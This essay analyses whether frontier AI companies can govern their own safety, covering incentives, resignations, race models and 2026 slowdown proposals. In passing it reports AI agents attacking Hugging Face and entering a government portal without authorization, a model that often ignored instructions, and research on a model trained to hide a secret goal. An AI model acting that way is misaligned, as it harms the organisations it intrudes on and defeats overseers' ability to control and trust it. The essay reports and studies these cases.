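Klein and Leffler had in mind qualities that buyers discover for themselves, such as the taste of a hamburger or the mileage of a car. Users can discover a chatbot's wrong answers in the same way. But if a model would help one user in ten million make a weapon, everyone else would still get an excellent product and would not discover the danger by using it. If the weapon were ever used, investigators might not trace it to the model.

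Customers find it hard to punish a company for risking a rare disaster before one happens, because a careless company usually looks just like a careful one. Suppose one developer runs a 1% risk of disaster with each release and another runs a 0.1% risk. After ten releases, the careless developer has a 90% chance of a clean record and the careful one has a 99% chance. Customers who compare their records will probably see no difference, and would see one only after a disaster.

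The public may also blame the whole industry for one company's accident, which would hurt careful developers too. Klein and Leffler noted that when buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, every firm in the industry loses sales, so each has less reason to keep its quality up. Customers know whose AI model they are using, but voters and politicians may not care which developer was at fault. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation even if its own models did no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

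Defenders of reputation can answer that near misses also do damage, so customers and the public don't have to wait for a catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, without being asked to. The economic damage was minimal, yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting AI development to slow down. Developers also publish some bad news about themselves. Mowshowitz, who thinks the idea of relying on self-regulation is laughable, still finds that risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and occasionally Google often contain things that embarrass them. And because the industry shares a reputation, careful companies have a reason to press careless ones to improve. Martin reported that OpenAI was working with Anthropic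 and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on voluntary standards.

This answer works only if near misses hurt a company, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost many customers over the attack on Hugging Face. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others, which he attributed to people disliking several of Anthropic's recent models and being impressed by OpenAI's new one. This is thin evidence, since it covers only one quarter, the attack didn't hurt OpenAI's customers, and Anthropic had had similar but milder incidents. Still, it is roughly what one would expect if business customers care a lot about whether a model works for them and much less about what it might do to strangers.

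### The race to the top

If customers won't pay for protection against the worst harms, someone at the company has to want it for other reasons. Amodei says Anthropic exists to provide that protection. He and six senior colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded the company in early 2021. He wrote in his September essay that its aim was "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Anthropic calls this a race to the top, in which one company's good safety practice pushes its rivals to copy it.

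In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei described how the race to the top is supposed to work. Other companies can use the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to adopt similar practices. Detailed public reports on risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry. He denied that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

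Amodei's main example is recruiting. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in X after a few candidates have told them this. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

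This mechanism is appealing because even a rival that doesn't care about safety has to hire good researchers to win. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he doesn't say what X was or which companies adopted it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite X whether or not it mattered to them. Rivals would then overestimate how much X helps with hiring, and might drop it when they found out.

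Safety frameworks are the best-known practice to have spread in this way. Anthropic introduced its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, pledging not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. Amodei hoped this would pressure competitors to make similar commitments and eventually lead to binding regulation. When TIME profiled the company in 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released similar policies.

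Anthropic published its framework first and its main rivals followed within about a year, as Amodei's theory predicts. But this order doesn't prove that they copied Anthropic. ChatGPT had drawn regulators' attention to AI, so all three companies had reason to show that they were taking precautions. A framework is also fairly easy to publish when the company is still some way from the framework's limits. The spread of frameworks therefore shows that rivals will copy a written promise, but not that they will keep it, and companies later rewrote their frameworks.

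The evidence of direct influence is better for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them in his September essay. Altman openly responded to him, saying that he agreed about the need to slow down and that OpenAI would accept them too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The companies have since let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz notes that the evaluators haven't been given everything an employee would see, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

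### Does a careful company have to be in front?

Amodei argues that Anthropic can do more to raise its rivals' standards as a leading company than it could have without building some of the world's most powerful models. A company nobody wants to work for or buy from can't put much pressure on others. He also thinks AI would be riskier if Anthropic didn't exist, because other companies would still build it.

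Anthropic's other reason for staying in front is research. Amodei told TIME that it is "an empirical question" what dangers AI systems will pose, and that answering it requires building and studying powerful systems. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an example from 2023, when Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was working on a version of Claude with a secret goal, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing to be an ordinary helpful assistant. He wanted to see whether standard training methods would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, thought they might, because simple deception is inefficient. To settle a disagreement like that, researchers need a model that can deceive them.

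This argument supports building powerful models more than it supports selling them. A company could presumably run Hubinger's experiment and keep the model to itself. But training frontier models costs billions of dollars, and Anthropic gets much of its money from customers and from investors who expect it to attract them.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, so that it can also lead a "race to the top" on safety, and that its rivals respond by speeding up in both races. That might be a good trade if the safety practices at the "top" were good enough, but he thinks they are still badly inadequate. He also points out that Amodei admits a company can run the race to the top from second place. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat and keep some of its influence.

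Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and calls the tension real, though he maintains that the race to the top works less well for a company that is behind. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy because the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He can also point out that the other companies were never likely to wait, since a race began even though Anthropic held back its first version of Claude in 2022. Mowshowitz also quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

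The disagreement depends on how much faster AI develops because Anthropic is at the front, and how much safer its rivals are because of its example. Nobody has good numbers for either. I think Mowshowitz's point about second place is the hardest to answer, because it doesn't require an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Amodei would have to show that the influence Anthropic gains by moving from second place to first is worth speeding up AI development, but in his essay he asserts that Anthropic gains influence without estimating how much.

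### What to look for in the record

If reputation is what keeps developers careful, they should be most careful about harms that customers notice quickly and can trace to one company, and they should improve after bad publicity. They should be less careful when a rival is about to take their customers, since they then have less future business to protect. Google's behaviour after ChatGPT fits this last prediction fairly well. Cheap or free models should have a similar effect if they push prices down toward costs. Reputation gives little reason to expect a developer to hold back a profitable model because of a danger its customers would never see.

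If a developer's mission is sincere, we should expect it to sometimes delay a release for safety, even when the delay loses money. Such a delay would be a costly signal, which is evidence of good intentions because a company without them would not accept the loss. We should also expect the developer to keep promises after they become expensive, including when its customers wouldn't notice a breach. If the race to the top also works, rivals should copy the substance of Anthropic's practices and keep following them when they cost money.

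It is less clear what a sincere developer should do when it thinks the whole industry is moving too fast. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. A company might well say this because it cared only about profit, or because it sincerely believed that slowing down alone would give the lead to a less careful developer.

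## The case against trust: profit wears self-governance down

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former directors of OpenAI, think profit makes it hard for a company to keep even a sincere safety promise over the years. In May 2024 they wrote in The Economist that they had once believed OpenAI could govern itself, but experience had taught them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", as quoted in Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024). They left the board in November 2023, when Altman returned as chief executive days after the board dismissed him.

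OpenAI should have been a favourable case for self-governance. Its founders meant it to put the public good ahead of profit, and its directors had a duty to protect that mission. Toner and McCauley concluded that "even with every advantage", arrangements like OpenAI's "will not suffice", according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). Put generally, the argument runs like this:

1. The pressure to put profit ahead of safety is large and constant.
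2. The people who would have to resist it owe their pay, promotion or position to people who feel it.
3. Outsiders see too little to correct the company.
4. So good intentions will not last.

The word "reliably" makes the claim more modest than it sounds. Suppose a company resists the temptation to take a serious shortcut on safety at 95% of its launches. Over twelve launches, the chance that it gives in at least once is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If it resists 99% of the time, the chance is still about 11%. This calculation assumes that launches are independent, but a company that has given in once may find it easier the next time, or it may become more careful.

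OpenAI's new directors disputed the former directors' account of events more than their conclusion. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied in The Economist that an outside review had not traced Altman's dismissal to concerns about the pace of AI development. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact, according to Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*. But they agreed that AI needs effective regulation. Both pairs had a stake in the dispute, since the former directors, Toner and McCauley, had lost a fight with Altman, and Taylor and Summers had taken over the board he returned to.

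The Decoder read the essay as mainly an attack on Altman's personality. Toner and McCauley did cite senior leaders who had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", an accusation the new board rejected. If Altman's character was the problem, OpenAI could fix it by replacing him, and the episode would be weak evidence about Google or Anthropic. The general argument therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on him.

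### Does the pressure let up?

Anthropic gets most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so several times a year it has to choose between more testing and more sales.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He said that over the past years safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2025). He was in a good position to know, since his team never got all the computing power OpenAI had promised it, but he soon joined Anthropic, a rival that advertises its concern for safety. Fortune (2024) named eight other people who had left OpenAI by that August, including co-founder John Schulman.

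Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig worried that the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules", as Tech Brew (2026) reported, though she didn't claim that the promise was a lie. A rule against letting ads shape answers costs the company little revenue while there are few ads, but more as advertising grows. Her example concerns privacy and manipulation rather than catastrophe, but a rule about testing could also become more expensive to keep.

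The same week, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter describing "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He gave no specific reason for leaving, so it's unclear what his letter is evidence of.

Commercial pressure doesn't always override safety. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that often ignored instructions, though it launched a cheaper model instead. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September with a warning about human extinction, said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared what it would do as the pressure grew, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His account is evidence that the pressure exists,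 but also that Anthropic had not given in to it.

### The price of speaking up

From at least 2019, OpenAI made departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned, which for many were most of their pay. The public learned of this in May 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit the month before, refused to sign and told a reporter. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

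That June, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that a company's own special governance structures can't change this. They asked developers to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report risks, and not to retaliate against people who speak publicly after other channels fail. Some signed anonymously, which is some evidence that they expected retaliation.

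A more recent case is less clear. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three deny breaking any rules. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

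OpenAI answered that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement. OpenAI's answer has some support, since the company had tolerated blunt public criticism from Korbak. Three weeks before his dismissal, he had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

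Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company with valuable secrets must be able to dismiss people who leak them. But OpenAI itself decided what was sensitive, investigated the breach and judged it. The researchers fear that their colleagues will now say less. That may well happen even if OpenAI's account is true, because few of them will want to guess which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired.

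Anthropic's response to Coxon looks better. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. An employee who depended entirely on his employer's goodwill would be unlikely to write that. But writing it is easier than stopping a launch, which nobody had asked Hubinger to do.

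Resistance can also fail because the staff want the company to grow. OODA Loop noted that more than 90% of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit when the board dismissed Altman. Some were surely loyal to him and some thought the directors had behaved badly, but many also owned shares whose value depended on the outcome.

### What reaches the outside

Toner said that she and the other directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. They had the legal power to fire the chief executive, but they relied mainly on him for information about the company. Customers and regulators would normally know even less. Toner has since called for independent auditors, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework".

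David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier model launches during his three and a half years at the company, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In October 2026 he resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". Such reports don't include their writers' opinions of the company, so most outsiders learned Robinson's only when he quit.

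Developers can also be slow to disclose bad news. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal without authorization, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company took "way too long" to tell his government.

The premise that outsiders see too little has weakened the most since 2024. *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay by a former employee, describes a company under so much scrutiny that he regularly read news in the press before it was announced internally. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders now learn a good deal, but much of it comes from leaks, resignations and accidents, usually after the company has decided what to do. The people who could look earlier have a credibility problem. According to Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, industry skeptics don't accept METR as a neutral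 evaluator because it has so many financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

### Motives, competence and staying power

Someone who distrusts a company may think that it doesn't want to be safe, that it doesn't know how, or that it won't keep trying. Critics often fail to distinguish these doubts, although different evidence is relevant to each.

Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said of the executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026, "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say," according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, is similarly skeptical of Meta, which she thinks began overseeing itself in about 2018 mainly to keep the government away. Jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence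 that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers, according to Khan in *Slippery slop*. This is direct evidence against Meta, but weaker evidence about a company whose founders left a comfortable employer over safety.

Robinson's distrust is mostly about competence. He objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He wants AI companies to draw on engineers from nuclear power and aviation, who build in several layers of protection so that no single mistake kills anyone. "The future depends on wisdom that Silicon Valley lacks," he wrote, as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. On this view, OpenAI's staff could be sincere and still cause a disaster. He considered staying to change the company but found that nearly impossible because everything moved so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's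 *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, and that it is expanding its work with outside evaluators. Two months earlier, it had disbanded the team that assessed its models' risks, though it said other teams had taken over the work, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*. The reply was about OpenAI's willingness to stop, while Robinson's complaint was largely about whether the company would recognize in time that it had to.

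Toner, McCauley, Leike and Hitzig chiefly doubt that self-governance can last under pressure from profit, although Toner and McCauley plainly distrusted Altman's honesty too. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have but believe nobody else will act responsibly and are "locked in a race to get there first". So he doubts how seriously OpenAI takes the danger, and whether Anthropic's self-governance can last while it is racing.

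These differences affect what a company could do to earn someone's trust. Accepting embedded evaluators is some evidence of good motives, because a company with much to hide would rather not have them. It is weaker evidence that the company knows how to control its models. And it does little to address Hitzig's kind of worry unless the company would find it hard to remove the evaluators.

Even a company that people trust completely may have no right to take the risk of building superintelligence on their behalf. Coxon also called the race to build it a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should start "from a private company's Slack". Altman has said that the world should accept some bad things happening in return for the technology's benefits, and the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) asks why he should be the one to strike that balance.

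### How much the resignations prove

People who resign in public are not a fair sample of a company's staff. If a developer had 5,000 employees and one in 500 would quit in protest however well it was run, it would receive ten alarming resignation letters even if it had done nothing unusual. Most people who leave don't write one. *Reflections on OpenAI* praises how the company "changes direction on a dime" and then commits fully. Robinson thought the same speed was dangerous.

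The sample is also skewed the other way, since people with unvested shares and a career in the industry have reason to keep quiet. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and shares there begin to vest after six, so he gave up that money and had nothing to gain by praising the company. But his post drew more than 125 million views, and that attention is also a reward. He worked on making models more capable, so he knew more about the race than about the safeguards.

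It is therefore more useful to consider what each person could see, and whether people who stayed say the same, than to count letters. Robinson's account is the strongest evidence here because he worked on the safety reports themselves and his complaint is fairly specific. Hubinger's reply shows that some people who aren't leaving also fear extinction.

Much of the best evidence also concerns one company, OpenAI. The two directors, Leike, Hitzig, Robinson and the three dismissed researchers all came from there. Leike's move to Anthropic suggests that he did not think every developer was equally bad. The evidence against Anthropic is thinner and mostly about the future. Anthropic is also younger, and it had not yet sold shares to the public when Sharma and Coxon left.

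Distrust of a company should change how far a reader relies on its word, but it doesn't show that the company's models are unsafe. A badly run developer's model may be harmless because it isn't capable enough to do much damage. Coxon himself told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. If OpenAI reports that a model passed its tests, someone who shares Robinson's doubts has less reason to be reassured, but hasn't learned that the model is dangerous.

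### Whether governments would do better

Toner and McCauley wanted governments to step in, but warned that badly designed laws could burden small companies and that large ones might shape the rules to suit themselves. Eighty percent of US adults believe the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows, according to Lawfare. But they don't necessarily trust it to do the job well. An Ipsos poll cited by City Journal found that most Democrats and most Republicans didn't know which party had the better plan for AI.

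Researchers' views are less clear. A survey of machine-learning researchers published by Zhang and colleagues in 2021 found high trust in international and scientific organizations to steer AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in Facebook or national militaries. The answers predate ChatGPT and all the resignations described above, so they are mainly of historical interest.

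Governments have often been slow to act. Doctors identified black lung in the mid-nineteenth century, but the US federal government didn't begin overseeing the coal dust that causes it until 1969. City Journal concludes that self-regulation is the most likely way to get sensible AI rules. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the companies to write such rules. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, replied that by this reasoning Congress could never oversee medicine or airplanes. Even Khan, who wants the government to act, writes that the executive branch has stopped enforcing laws against the wealthy and that Congress struggles to pass popular bills.

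Nuclear power is the best example for defenders of self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. It has made the industry safer over nearly five decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), whose author sits on the institute's advisory board. He thinks it worked because the industry supplied the best experts. He thinks self-regulation works in other industries, such as finance and aviation, because companies fear disaster and know the government might impose something harsher. He doubts Washington can still make that threat credibly to AI companies.

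This example is largely consistent with Toner and McCauley's argument. They argued that a company can't be relied on to govern itself, but the nuclear companies let their competitors inspect them, and a federal regulator oversaw them too. AI developers have nothing comparable yet. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to regulate themselves. President Trump called the pledge "morally binding".

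Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had argued that month in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that AI developers must make decisions in the public interest. He then objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the pledge lets them define the scope of their own oversight. In 2024 he and Blair Levin wrote for Brookings that safety standards should be enforceable and the same for everyone. Otherwise, they warned, some companies would skimp on safety for profit and leave society to bear the consequences. They worry that even if most developers stay honest, one that doesn't can push the others to follow.

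## The case that competition matters more than character

Taken further, Wheeler and Levin's worry implies that it hardly matters who runs an AI company. A company that sincerely cares about safety and pauses for more tests loses customers, staff and investors to a rival that doesn't pause. It can then speed up again or shrink, and either way the less careful company determines how fast AI is developed. If this is right, replacing a bad chief executive with a good one achieves little, and only a rule that binds every company would help.

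### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

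A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. This recklessness decides the race when µ is close to 0, but it gains little when µ is large, because skill then mostly decides who wins.

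Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, which the three researchers thought was close to the real situation in 2013. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains s × e × d/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it d/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at

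s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if this comes to more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and have a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2 and have an 80% chance. None of them gains anything by this, because they have all cut safety equally and each still has the same 1/n chance of winning.

One might expect teams that know more to be more careful, but Armstrong and colleagues found that they usually take more risks. Setting µ to 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

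| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival just behind it has a reason to cut safety. In the model of an AI race in "Racing to the Precipice", when every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, a measure of how much each team minds a rival winning. A big enough lead therefore lets the leader take every precaution.

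There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes the race safer. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. When capability matters little relative to risk-taking and enmity between teams is low, teams that know everyone's capability can also be safer than teams that know only their own.

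No outcome is worse for these teams than a disaster, yet they risk one anyway. Their attitudes still matter, since a team that didn't mind losing would have no reason to cut safety. But a sincere company may mind losing very much if it thinks its rivals are careless. Coxon described people at Anthropic roughly this way.

### Two companies, two tables

The same trap appears in a simpler game between two companies, A and B, each of which can either be cautious or race. The payoffs below are invented and cover everything a company cares about, including money, reputation and its leaders' consciences.

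| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B is cautious, A gets 6 by being cautious and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by being cautious and 3 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 3, though each would get 6 if both were cautious. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Its only stable outcome is that both race, because in every other outcome at least one company could do better by changing its own choice.

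Suppose A's leaders become more scrupulous, and would feel bad enough about cutting corners to beat a cautious rival that the 8 is worth only 5 to them. B's leaders haven't changed, so B still races whatever A does. A then gets 3 by racing and 1 by being cautious, so it races too, and both companies act as they did before.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) answered this kind of argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They agreed that competition can push AI companies to spend too little on safety. But they argued that the companies needn't be in a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs depend on things that people can change, such as liability, regulation and what customers demand. Suppose that these penalize any company that races against a cautious rival, so that the 8 becomes a 5 for both companies:

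| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B is cautious, A now gets 6 by being cautious and only 5 by racing, so mutual caution is stable. Mutual racing is stable too, because a company that is cautious alone still gets 1 instead of 3. What A should do depends on what it expects from B. If q is the probability that B will be cautious, A should be cautious only if

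6q + 1(1 − q) > 5q + 3(1 − q)

which means that q must be above two-thirds.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which here is q, the chance that a company's rival will be cautious. The other four concern payoffs: more to gain from mutual caution, less to lose by being cautious alone, less to gain by racing alone, and more to lose if everyone races. Small changes in payoffs can matter a lot. If a company that is cautious alone gets 2 instead of 1, it needs only a 50% chance that its rival will be cautious to make caution worthwhile. If it gets 4, caution is the better choice whatever the rival does.

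Embedded evaluators could raise q because they could tell A whether B was being careful. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

### The companies take up the argument

According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They called for a mechanism to slow AI development. If they had thought their own bosses were the problem, they could have asked those bosses to slow down. Altman said he supported pacing, CBS News reported in *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

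In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down, perhaps with other developers, but that some of those developers might not agree, according to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). An agreement might also be illegal because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be allowed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*. Altman then said publicly that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman* (2026).

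In his essay of 12 September, Amodei blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse. He wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast capabilities grow. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, governments might have to give them limited exemptions from antitrust law to do this. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or releasing it. Amodei argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of the time. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He also claimed that a coordinated slowdown would let developers keep their commercial advantage. In the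 first table, it would move both companies from 3 to 6 without either risking a 1.

His essay of 30 November set out five principles for a law, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarizes:

1. Developers must assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
2. Government agencies or authorized outsiders test models, and can block any that pose an unacceptable risk.
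3. Embedded evaluators check that safeguards are working.
4. A newly trained model must wait 60 to 90 days before it can help build its successor.
5. Regulators can stop the training or release of models above certain levels of capability if their safeguards aren't strong enough.

The newer principles go well beyond what Amodei had wanted earlier in the year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had proposed treating AI models like airplanes, with mandatory outside testing and a government power to block or reverse their release. The newer principles also cover training and a company's internal use of its models. Competition is a good reason to include these, because a developer that can't sell a model can still use it to build the next one. A rule about releases alone would therefore let the race continue inside the companies.

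The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, Anthropic already waits 14 days before using new frontier models to work on future ones, except for safety research. If training took no time, a 14-day wait would still allow about 26 generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four.

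Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. Both positions help address the criticism that such rules would mainly favour established companies. Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that the risk assessments would restrain anyone. He can't see how to write a requirement that would stop Meta, xAI or Anthropic from complying on paper while ignoring its purpose.

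Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They also wrote that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

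Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, though they also proposed using other tests. The measure has serious gaps, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. It covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text. OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress came from later stages. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as nearly equal. Developers also split text into pieces differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

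OpenAI had published its scores a week earlier, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. In the race model, openness about capability can be dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy makes it hard for teams to build enough trust for an agreement. OpenAI says it lacks information about its rivals' precautions. That information would help a company in the second table, but Armstrong and colleagues did not model it separately.

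Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea". In its current form, a company that broke the limit would lose nothing, so the proposal wouldn't change anyone's incentives.

### A few months behind

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A careful company therefore loses ground while its rivals keep releasing models.

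But losing six weeks is very different from losing the race. In the model, the first AI is so powerful that finishing second is worth nothing to a team with an enmity of 1. In today's market, companies often finish second and keep selling. By the rough estimate earlier, Anthropic could cover the revenue lost in a three-month delay with a small part of its cash. Caution also takes computing power. OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That would leave a developer with a fixed supply of chips about 83% of its computing power for everything else. OpenAI also paused some training that month, while Anthropic saw no need to, yet OpenAI remained one of the leaders.

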